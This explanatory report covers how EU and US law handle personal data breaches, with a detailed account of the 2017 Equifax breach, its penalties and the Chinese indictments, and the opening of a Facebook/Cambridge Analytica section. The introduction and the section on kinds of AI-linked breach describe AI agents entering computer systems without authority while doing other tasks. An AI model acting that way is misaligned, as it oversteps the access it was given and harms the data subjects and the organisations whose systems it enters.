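# Accountability for AI-linked data breaches: what past cross-border leaks show about enforcement

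## When personal data leaks: what the law requires in the EU and the US

A personal data breach is a security failure that exposes information about people to someone with no right to it, or that alters, loses or destroys that information. Breaches range from a misaddressed email to the theft of records on hundreds of millions of people. Companies often keep the data of customers from many countries on the same systems, so a single failure can involve authorities in several countries with very different powers. European regulators can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, federal agencies, state officials and private claimants rely mostly on lawsuits and settlements. Governments and legislatures respond with hearings, sanctions, indictments of foreign agents and new laws. Since 2023, all of them have also had to deal with breaches in which an artificial intelligence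 system leaked the data, helped a criminal steal it or, in 2026, entered a computer system without being told to.

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the privacy law that has applied since May 2018, defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorized disclosure or access. An outsider who reads a file without copying it has therefore caused a breach, and so has an employee who deletes the only copy of a patient register, even by accident. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include an email address, a location trace or the text of a conversation with a chatbot. A breach requires a failure of security, so a company that sells data it had promised to keep private may seriously violate the GDPR without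 having suffered one.

### Who may have to answer

Under the GDPR, primary responsibility for a leak falls on the controller, the organisation that determines the purposes and means of using the data. The controller must follow the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does. A processor is a supplier, such as a cloud host or a payroll firm, that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. Processors have their own security duties, so if a hacker gets in through a supplier, both organisations can come under investigation.

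Executives are seldom held personally responsible for a company's data breach. Under the GDPR, the company usually bears the fine. American agencies have occasionally gone further. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly that also bound its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, including at future businesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about security, but dropped the case in November 2025.

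Intruders are the obvious culprits but usually the hardest to prosecute, since many work from countries that will not extradite them. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish it too. Under both laws, a prosecutor has to show that the person meant to get in.

The GDPR has no special category for AI developers, the companies that train a model and offer or run it, and their role depends on the facts. When a developer's own chatbot exposes its customers' conversations, the developer is a controller like any other. When a hospital or bank runs a service on the model, the developer may be that organisation's processor. When somebody uses the model to steal data from a third party, the developer may have had no connection with that data.

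### Three kinds of AI-linked breach

Leaks caused by AI products or AI-written code are the most familiar legally. For example, a chatbot shows one customer's messages to another, or a programmer publishes an application whose AI-generated code leaves a database open, and there may be no attacker. The law of ordinary software faults fits these cases well because some organisation held the data and failed to protect it. The organisation that chose to run the faulty code still has that duty even if a model wrote the code.

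An AI-assisted attack is an intrusion by a person who uses AI as a tool. Criminal law applies to that person as it does to any other intruder, and the breached organisation still has to explain its security. The new question is whether the AI developer did enough to prevent misuse. Data protection law does little to answer it, because its security duty covers data that an organisation itself processes, and the developer never held the victim's records.

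An agent intrusion happens when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, enters a system without authority and without anyone telling it to. When a criminal directs an agent to attack a bank, that is an AI-assisted attack, however little the criminal does afterwards. But if the agent was supposed to be doing something else, no person intended the intrusion, so the intent that the ordinary computer crime offence requires is missing.

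The breached organisation has the same legal duties when the intruder is an AI agent, because the definition of a breach does not depend on who got in. It is much less clear whether the agent's developer is the controller of the personal data the agent picked up. One could argue that it is, because the developer decided to run the agent, chose its task and tools, and afterwards holds the logs, and storing personal data in a log is itself processing. But a controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, and here nobody decided to collect the data. It is also unclear whether the GDPR applies when the agent runs outside the EU. The GDPR covers processing that belongs to the activities of an establishment in the EU, and it covers organisations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. An agent that runs in the US and ends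 up in a European server does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

### Security, notice and compensation under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR sets out the general principle that anyone who processes personal data must ensure "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Article 32 adds detail, requiring both controllers and processors to adopt technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the likely harm to people. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing.

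The standard is therefore relative, and a small clinic does not owe the same precautions as a global platform. An organisation can suffer a breach without having broken the law if its defences were reasonable but the attacker was skilled enough to defeat them. However, the accountability rule in Article 5(2) requires the controller to show that its measures were appropriate. If regulators take the reference to the state of the art seriously, cheap and capable AI attack tools should raise the standard over time, since defences that were adequate against human attackers may no longer suit the risk.

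Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify its data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the law in each country, without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The controller may skip the notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affects, the likely consequences and the steps the controller is taking. A controller that does not yet know all this can send the information in stages, and one that misses the deadline must give reasons. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. ISW Legal's *Notification of a breach to the supervisory authority* stresses that controllers must record every breach, even those they decide not to report.

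Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a controller must tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, which is a higher threshold than for notifying the regulator. The notice must be in plain language and sent without undue delay. The controller need not tell them if the stolen data was unreadable, for instance because of strong encryption, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely. If contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. A regulator that disagrees with a controller's assessment can order it to tell people.

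Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation. The damage may be "material or non-material", so distress can count as well as lost money. A controller or processor avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the Austrian postal service, which had inferred people's party sympathies for marketing purposes. The court held that claimants must show actual damage, not just an infringement, but that national courts may not reject claims because the damage is too slight.

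### How high a fine can go

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for infringements of the more technical duties, including Articles 32, 33 and 34, and €20 million or 4% for infringements of the basic principles, including Article 5(1)(f). In both cases, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million.

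| Worldwide annual turnover | Ceiling under Articles 32–34 | Ceiling under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €10 million | €20 million |
| €500 million | €10 million | €20 million |
| €2 billion | €40 million | €80 million |

For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €40 million if the regulator relies on Article 32 and €80 million if it relies on Article 5(1)(f). The same unpatched server can infringe both articles. A regulator may find both infringements, but if they arise from the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the more serious one. A company's lawyers will therefore often argue that a security lapse falls under Article 32, which has the lower maximum.

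"Turnover" here means the turnover of the whole economic group, so a small subsidiary of a large corporation faces the large corporation's ceiling. In a 2023 judgment on the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Below the ceiling, regulators weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected, the kind of data, earlier infringements, cooperation and whether the company reported the breach itself. Ceilings are therefore a poor guide to what companies actually pay. Member states may decide whether and how far their regulators can fine public bodies. Britain kept the same structure after leaving the EU, with fixed sums of £8.7 million and £17.5 million in place of the euro amounts.

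Besides fining a company, a regulator can order it to change its systems or stop processing data altogether. For a business that depends on a single product, a ban may hurt more than a fine. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds duties specifically for AI developers.

### One lead authority, and how the others object

Each EU country has at least one data protection authority. If a company's systems serve people in all 27 member states, separate investigations of one breach would be wasteful and could reach contradictory results. The GDPR therefore gives cross-border cases to a lead authority, the one in the country where the company has its main establishment.

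Under the GDPR, a controller's main establishment is its central administration in the EU or, if different, the EU office that decides why and how to use personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. Many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads a large share of the biggest cases. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national regulator whose residents it affects may act against it directly. A foreign AI developer that has not yet opened a European office can therefore face several regulators at once.

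The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which include those whose residents the breach substantially affects and those that have received complaints. They have four weeks to raise what the GDPR calls a "relevant and reasoned objection". An objection must concern whether there is an infringement or whether the proposed action against the company is lawful, and it must clearly demonstrate the significance of the risks that the draft poses to people's rights. An objection that only says the lead authority is too soft would fail this test. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft. If it does not, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, and the Board settles it by a vote that binds the lead authority. Objections can raise a fine substantially,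 but they also take time.

In exceptional circumstances, a regulator that needs to act urgently may impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without going through the lead authority. Critics have long complained that the system is slow, and another EU regulation, which will apply from April 2027, will generally give the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with extensions for complex cases.

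### The Digital Omnibus and the 72-hour rule

The EU's notification rules may soon loosen. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. A controller must currently notify the regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk. Under the proposal, it would have to notify only if the breach is likely to create a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The deadline would increase from 72 hours to 96.

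The new threshold matters more than the longer deadline. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed the extra time but expected it to make very little practical difference for most companies, because a first report has few details and the rest follow later under any deadline. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June 2026 draft by officials working for the member states' governments, describes the new threshold as aligning the test for telling the regulator with the existing test for telling the people affected. Controllers would still have to assess and document each breach. The EDPB would publish a common template for notices and lists of circumstances that do and do not amount to a high risk.

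In a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, arguing that they would cut paperwork without affecting the protection of individuals. That is reasonable for the many trivial notices that regulators now receive, but less convincing for breaches that fall between trivial and serious. At present, a regulator that hears of a breach can overrule a controller that judged the risk too low to tell anyone. Under the new test, a controller that made this judgement would not have to inform the regulator, which would learn of the mistake only from a complaint, a journalist or an inspection of the controller's records.

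The same opinion strongly opposed another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. The definition also affects breach reporting, because a company that loses data outside it has nothing to notify. The member states agreed with the regulators and kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). They also rejected a single EU portal for reporting incidents. Instead, they want an entry point in each country, an EU-level information point, and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border notification, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

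None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The agreed text includes the 96-hour deadline and changes which breaches require a notice, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections it describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not breach notices. The EU's heads of government had asked for a deal before the end of 2026, but final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Much is still unsettled, as *Ranking* (2026), a scorecard by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more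 than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package.

### The United States: many laws and many enforcers

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Congress has passed separate laws for health records (1996), children's data online (1998) and financial institutions (1999), each with its own regulator. A retailer, a social network or an AI company may fall outside all of them. Bills for a general privacy law made some progress in 2022 and 2024 but stalled, largely because legislators disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue under it. States have passed their own laws, and companies with customers across the country must now comply with dozens of overlapping sets of rules.

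The FTC has become the closest thing the US has to a general federal privacy regulator. It relies on a much older power, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company deceives its customers if its privacy policy promises strong security that it does not provide. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The hotel group Wyndham, which hackers had entered three times, argued that this power did not cover cybersecurity, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2015. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing.

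The FTC's weakness is that it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties, now above $50,000 per violation, from a company that breaks an existing FTC order or one of the agency's specific rules, or that knowingly engages in conduct the FTC has already condemned in a case against someone else. It also used to obtain refunds for consumers by going directly to court, but the Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A first data security case therefore tends to end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing, sets up a security programme, submits to regular outside assessments and stays under an FTC order for 20 years, during which violating the order can bring civil penalties. An AI developer with no history at the FTC thus faces less risk of a fine from the agency than under the GDPR,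 which allows the maximum fine even for a first infringement.

In the US, breach notification is mainly a matter of state law. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003, and every state has had one since Alabama passed its law in 2018. A typical statute requires a company to tell residents when someone has acquired their unencrypted personal information, and often to tell the state attorney general as well. Florida allows 30 days, as California has since January 2026, while other states require only notice without unreasonable delay. State laws also define personal information more narrowly than EU law does. Most protect a name in combination with data such as a social security number, driving licence number or bank account details, and many have added medical or biometric data. A leaked chatbot conversation, which is personal data in the EU, may therefore trigger no duty to notify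 in much of the US.

State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, can seek money for a company's first violation, which the FTC often cannot do. They sue under state consumer protection statutes, many of which allow a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 in California. A court may count each affected customer as a violation, so the theoretical totals are enormous and companies have strong reasons to settle. After a large breach, the attorneys general usually form a coalition, investigate together and negotiate one settlement for dozens of states. California has also passed a law for developers of the most advanced AI models.

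The SEC's rule protects investors rather than the people whose data has leaked. Since December 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The deadline runs from that decision, not from the discovery of the breach, but the company must decide without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure for national security or public safety. Because materiality depends on the effect on the company, a very large firm might not have to disclose the theft of thousands of intimate records under this rule, but it might well have to disclose a cyberattack that shut down its factories without exposing any personal data.

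Private lawsuits are the remaining route. They follow nearly every large breach within days, usually as class actions on behalf of all the victims. To sue in federal court, a claimant needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Breach victims often struggle to show an injury when criminals have their data but have not yet used it, for example to open a credit card in their name. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false label had stayed in the company's files and a risk of future harm alone does not support a claim for damages.

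Lower federal courts disagree about when data breach victims have standing to sue. Some accept standing when thieves have published the data on criminal forums or already misused part of it, or when the claimant has spent time and money on protection. Others treat that spending as the claimant's own choice, which does not establish standing. European claimants must also prove damage under Article 82 of the GDPR, but a European court may accept distress that some US federal judges would consider too speculative. State courts need not follow the federal standing rule. California lets residents claim damages set by statute, originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, without proving loss when thieves take certain unencrypted data from a business that failed to maintain reasonable security. At the original minimum, a class of one million Californians could claim $100 million.

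## The Equifax breach of 2017

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, companies that collect records of people's debts and payments and sell reports on them to lenders. Most of the people in its files never chose to deal with it and have no practical way to leave. In 2017 intruders copied the names and birth dates of about 147 million Americans from its systems, along with Social Security numbers for nearly all of them. Lenders use these numbers to check identity, and people can rarely change them. The intruders also reached the records of millions of people in Britain and thousands in Canada, so regulators in all three countries investigated.

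### The flaw and the 76 days

The intruders used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Equifax ran it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned of the flaw, and a fix was available. Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators the next day, and its security team told staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours. The FTC (2019) alleged that nobody checked whether the systems had been patched.

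The *Final Notice* (2023) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, gives the fullest account of why Equifax had not installed the fix. Equifax's mailing list was out of date, so some of the people who should have installed it never got the message. The employee who oversaw the team responsible for the software got the message but did not spot the flaw. Equifax also scanned its network for the flaw, but the scanner searched only top-level folders and missed the one containing it.

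By 10 March, two days after the warning, outsiders were probing Equifax's systems for the flaw. The theft began on 13 May. The intruders found a file of administrators' passwords in plain text, and because Equifax had not isolated its databases from each other, those passwords gave them access to far more than the dispute website. SecurityWeek reported that they ran 9,000 queries on 48 unrelated databases.

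Equifax had equipment that should have detected data leaving the network, but it could not read the traffic because its security certificate had expired 19 months earlier. The House Oversight Committee, in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), counted more than 300 expired certificates at the company. On 29 July staff renewed the certificate on the monitoring equipment and saw suspicious traffic almost at once.

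Equifax told the public on 7 September, 40 days after it discovered the breach. By then it had called in the FBI, hired investigators, built a website and call centre for American victims and prepared letters to the state attorneys general. Demand immediately overwhelmed both the website and the call centre.

### Records from Britain and Canada

Equifax's British subsidiary, Equifax Ltd, had been sending customer records to its parent's servers in Georgia for two products, an identity check sold to businesses and a credit report service for consumers. It stopped sending records for the identity check in 2016 but never made sure the parent deleted the old ones. Under data protection law, the subsidiary was the controller and the American parent was its processor.

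The FCA eventually counted 13,764,291 affected people in Britain and 19,000 in Canada. The intruders saw only a name and date of birth for 12.3 million of the people in Britain. They also saw driving licence numbers for 28,649 people, and login details with passwords and partial card numbers for 14,961.

Equifax Inc., the parent company, had concluded by 29 August 2017 that British data might be involved. It told the leadership of its UK subsidiary, Equifax Ltd, on 7 September, about five minutes before the public announcement. One Equifax Ltd employee, the executive responsible for its security, had heard of an incident on 1 September while visiting Georgia. By his account, the parent's head of security warned him that he would be "walked off site" if he asked more questions or told anyone. The FCA learned of the breach from the press on the morning of 8 September and telephoned Equifax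 Ltd, which could not say how many Britons were affected.

On 15 September Equifax Ltd published a notice that it would probably need to contact fewer than 400,000 British consumers. It believed at the time that the breach might affect more than 15 million, but it planned to write only to those who had lost the most data. News outlets reported 400,000 as the total. When the FCA pressed for a correction, the company answered that it was not responsible for journalists' misreadings, that the full figure would cause alarm and overload its call centre, and that publishing it could move the parent's share price. It clarified the number on 10 October. The FCA accepted that the company had not meant the original wording to mislead, but punished it for failing to correct the notice.

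The GDPR did not yet apply in 2017, and its 72-hour rule might not have sped up the first report. European regulators treat a controller as aware of a breach when its processor tells it, so Equifax Ltd's 72 hours would have started only with the call on 7 September. The parent, as processor, would have been at fault for the delay.

### The penalties

| Date | Authority | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
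| June 2018 | Eight US state financial regulators | State banking law | Order to improve security, no fine |
| September 2018 | UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data Protection Act 1998 | £500,000 |
| April 2019 | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law for businesses | Compliance agreement, no power to fine |
| July 2019 | FTC | FTC Act; Safeguards Rule | Consumer fund of $300 million, rising to $425 million if needed |
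| July 2019 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer Financial Protection Act 2010 | $100 million civil penalty |
| July 2019 | 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico | Mainly state consumer protection law | $175 million |
| October 2023 | FCA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 206 | £11,164,400 |

The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, fined Equifax Ltd the most that the 1998 Act allowed. In its statement, reproduced in *Credit reference agency Equifax fined for security breach* (Dissent, 2018), the ICO cited the number of victims, the type of data, and the company's failure to follow its own policies and the law. It found infringements of five of the Act's eight principles, including those on security, data retention and sending data abroad. Equifax Ltd also never used its contractual right to check its parent's compliance, according to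 Hunton's *UK ICO Fines Equifax for 2017 Breach*.

Had the GDPR applied, the maximum fine would have been much higher, at roughly $126 million, or 4% of the Equifax group's 2016 revenue of about $3.1 billion. The regulator might not have imposed a fine close to that maximum, but £500,000 was a trivial sum for a company of that size.

The FCA was not bound by the ICO's limit, and its fine was 22 times the ICO's. The FCA dealt with some of the same failures under financial services rules, which make a regulated firm fully responsible for work it outsources. Equifax Ltd did not treat sending data to its parent as outsourcing, so it did not apply its usual checks, even though it knew the parent had serious problems with patching. The FCA also penalised the company's misleading public statements and its handling of complaints. The fine would have been £15,949,200 without a 30% discount for settling.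 In announcing it, the FCA noted that Equifax had already received a 15% reduction for cooperating, compensating consumers and overhauling its security. The case took six years, and lawyers at Bird & Bird could not see why (*FCA fines Equifax 11 million for 2017 cybersecurity customer data breach*, 2023).

The British approach is somewhat awkward because it asks a subsidiary to supervise its owner, even though the owner appoints the subsidiary's directors and controls its computers. In this case, the subsidiary's security chief also reported to the owner. The FCA treated that imbalance as a risk the subsidiary should have managed. Still, the British regulators had authority over Equifax Ltd, and fining it was the direct way to penalise a failure that happened in Georgia.

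The American settlement of 22 July 2019 was far larger. Its three parts add up to a minimum of $575 million, and the extra $125 million for the fund brings the maximum to $700 million. The FTC accused Equifax of unfair and deceptive practices, because its privacy policy had promised "reasonable" safeguards, and of breaking the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial institutions to run a security programme. Because the FTC's power to fine was so limited, the federal civil penalty went through the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator. Indiana and Massachusetts settled separately in 2020, for about $19.5 million and $18.2 million respectively.

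Equifax also had to have its security assessed every two years by an outside assessor, whom the FTC could veto. IAPP's *Equifax to pay $575M to settle with FTC, CFPB, US states* pointed out that the deal's monetary relief went only to Americans, although the authorities called it a "global settlement".

Some accounts give a much larger total. Dissent (2019), in *Equifax Reaches $1.4 Billion Data Breach Settlement in Consumer Class Action*, cited a report that valued the settlement of the consumers' lawsuit alone at $1.4 billion or more. Equifax promised to spend about $1 billion of that on its own security over five years. It would have had to spend much of this anyway, so the sum is a poor measure of punishment. Investors who had sued over the fall in the share price settled for $149 million in 2020.

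### What the settlement money bought

The class action and the regulators' settlement shared one fund of at least $380.5 million, made up of the regulators' $300 million and an allowance for the consumers' lawyers. Victims could claim up to $20,000 for documented losses and time, with time valued at $25 an hour. They could also choose four years of credit monitoring, which alerts people when somebody applies for credit in their name, or a cash alternative. Everyone affected got seven years of help with identity theft, whether or not they made a claim.

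The cash alternative caused trouble. It was meant for people who already had credit monitoring and would keep it for six months, and the settlement set aside only $31 million for it. But news reports told people that they could collect $125, and millions had reason to think they qualified. At $125 each, the money was enough for 248,000 people, or about one victim in 600. A million claimants would have received $31 each, and four million would have received less than $8 each. The FTC warned on 31 July 2019, nine days after the announcement, that claimants would get far less than $125 (Honaker, 2022). A second cap of $31 million applied to the first round of claims for time.

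Payments were also slow. The court approved the settlement in January 2020, but objectors appealed and it took effect only in January 2022. The first cash payments went out in December 2022. Because money was left over, the administrator lifted both caps and distributed the remainder, and none of it went back to Equifax. The last payments went out between 7 November and 20 December 2024 (Equifax, 2024).

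According to the Equifax Data Breach Settlement's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the fund paid tens of thousands of documented claims in full. But claimants had to show that a fraud was "fairly traceable" to the breach, which is hard when the same details may have leaked from several companies. If a foreign military took the data for intelligence purposes, as American prosecutors later alleged, most victims will never see a fraud they could trace to the breach.

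### Hearings, reports and the free credit freeze

Equifax's chief information officer and chief security officer retired a week after the company announced the breach. The chief executive, Richard Smith, retired on 26 September 2017, giving up that year's bonus but keeping his pension. In early October he testified before several committees of Congress. *Data Breach at Equifax* (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017), a business school case study, opens with his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

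Smith told Congress that the breach happened largely because one employee had failed to forward the warning email. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior vice president whom Equifax had dismissed the day before the first hearing. Payne replied that nobody should expect an executive to forward alerts to staff several levels below. The evidence mostly supports Payne. Forwarding the email might have prompted someone to install the fix, but it would not have renewed the certificates, separated the databases or encrypted the passwords.

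The Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated the breach for 14 months and reviewed more than 122,000 pages. Their December 2018 report called the breach "entirely preventable," blamed unclear lines of authority between the people who wrote security policy and the people who ran the systems, and made seven recommendations. The Democrats on the House Oversight and Science committees agreed about the causes in *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), but complained that the majority had ignored their proposals for reform.

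The sharpest of those disagreements was about money. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner, which Congress never passed, would have imposed automatic penalties on credit bureaus that lose personal data. In September 2018, before any federal agency had acted, the House Oversight Committee Democrats calculated in *Warren and Cummings Release New GAO Report on Major Failures by Equifax* (2018) that the bill would have cost Equifax $1.5 billion. That is fifteen times the civil penalty the company later paid to the CFPB.

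Congress made credit freezes free after the breach. A freeze stops a bureau from releasing someone's credit file to new lenders, so a thief with a stolen Social Security number will usually fail to open an account. Many states had let the bureaus charge for one, often $5 to $10 at each bureau. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which President Trump signed in May 2018, ended the charges that September. It also requires the bureaus to place a freeze within one business day of an online or telephone request and to lift it within an hour of a request to do so.

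This benefit, unlike the settlement, covered everyone with a credit file. But it was a small part of a law that mainly relaxed rules for banks, and victims had to contact each bureau themselves. The measure did not raise the penalty for losing data or set a security standard for credit bureaus. The next major findings came in March 2019, when EPIC's *Senate Report Finds Equifax failed to Address Known Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) reported that a Senate subcommittee had found Equifax aware of its weaknesses for years. By then, there was little energy left for legislation.

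### The indictment of four Chinese officers

On 10 February 2020 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei, whom they identified as members of a Chinese army research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, listed nine counts, including unauthorised access, wire fraud and economic espionage. Prosecutors alleged that the four routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries.

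Governments seldom prosecute each other's soldiers for spying, partly because their own do the same. Attorney General William Barr acknowledged this in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*. He said that ordinary military and intelligence work should not normally be prosecuted, but argued that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data did not count as such work. The charges also covered trade secrets, namely Equifax's database designs and compilations of data. The case therefore involved commercial theft, which the United States had long said states should not commit. China's foreign ministry denied everything the next day, saying that its personnel "never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges Four Chinese Military Hackers in Huge Equifax Data Breach* (2020).

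There has been no public sign of an arrest. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the FBI's deputy director conceded the day the charges were announced that the bureau could not take the four into custody, according to Digital Trends. The deputy director hoped they would eventually slip up, which in practice means travelling to a country that would hand them over.

Indicted hackers are sometimes arrested, though more often the hired helpers than the officers. In 2017 the United States charged two Russian intelligence officers and two criminal hackers over the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, which arrested him, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison. The officers remained out of reach. Such an indictment is therefore useful mostly for what it makes public. It names people and a unit,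 sets out evidence that the government could otherwise keep secret, limits where the accused can travel and gives allies something to cite. Critics reply that charges nobody can enforce show weakness, and that other states may charge American officers in return. The indictment gave the people whose data was stolen no compensation and no way to get the data back.

Equifax benefited from the allegation that the Chinese state was behind the breach. Its *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* now describes the breach as an attack by "members of the Chinese military", although no court has tested this. The allegation did not sway regulators. The American authorities had settled with Equifax seven months before the alleged hackers were charged, without waiting to learn who they were, and in 2023 the FCA still called the attack "entirely preventable". The argument that no reasonable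 security would stop a foreign army may be plausible in other cases, but it was weak here because the flaw was public, the fix was free and Equifax had told its own staff to install it.

### Who answered personally

No regulator took action against an individual for the security failure. The FTC, the CFPB and the states named only the company, and the ICO and the FCA fined only its British subsidiary. A stricter British regime that makes senior managers personally answerable to the FCA did not apply to firms of this type until December 2019. Smith and the two technology chiefs lost their jobs but paid no fine. In his account, Smith blamed Payne, who was less senior than any of them.

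Two employees were convicted of insider trading. Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of Equifax's American divisions, worked out that the company had been breached and sold shares worth more than $950,000 before the public knew. In 2019 a court sentenced him to four months in prison. Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager who had helped build the website for victims, bet on a fall in the share price and received eight months of home confinement. Four senior executives had also sold $1.8 million of shares within days of the company discovering the breach. A board committee concluded that none of them had known about it, and prosecutors did not charge them.

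The 2019 settlement was meant to make personal responsibility clearer. Equifax had to put a named employee in charge of its security programme, and its board or a board committee must certify every year that the company is complying with the order. Directors who sign a false certificate would find it much harder to blame someone's failure to forward an email, as Smith did.

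## Facebook: Cambridge Analytica and the leaks that followed

The data on up to 87 million Facebook users that reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, left through a channel that Facebook had built for app developers, whereas the Equifax intruders exploited a flaw. The story broke in March 2018 and led to a $5 billion penalty in the United States, a record for a privacy case. Facebook, which renamed its parent company Meta in 2021, later received three large Irish fines over other leaks and has paid none of them so far.

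### How a quiz reached 87 million people

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid Facebook users a few dollars each to take a personality quiz. To take it, about 270,000 people installed an app and let it read their profiles. At the time, Facebook also let apps read data about a user's friends unless those friends had changed a separate setting. On average, each installation exposed the data of about 320 friends who had not taken the quiz. Australia's privacy regulator counted 53 people in the country who installed the app and 311,127 whose data it may have exposed.

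Kogan passed the profiles to Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to match them with voter records and aim political messages at Americans. The FTC later alleged that the quiz had included a false promise not to collect names or other identifying details. Kogan broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing the data on, but he had obtained it through the ordinary developer interface, with the kind of access that Facebook gave to many other apps.

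Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015. It removed the app and obtained written assurances that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deleted the data, but it did not tell the users. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told the Observer and the New York Times that copies survived. Facebook replied that it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, since people had knowingly provided their information and nobody had infiltrated its systems. Nobody had infiltrated the systems, but the friends of the app's users had not knowingly provided anything to Kogan.

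Computer crime laws were of little use in holding anyone to account, because Facebook had given Kogan his access. Regulators instead asked whether Facebook had told users the truth about who could see their data, and whether it had checked what developers did with it.

Facebook announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it let existing developers keep that access for at least another year. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra noted in his dissenting statement (Chopra, 2019) that Kogan was among these developers and that some favoured developers kept the access well into 2018.

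### The British and American penalties

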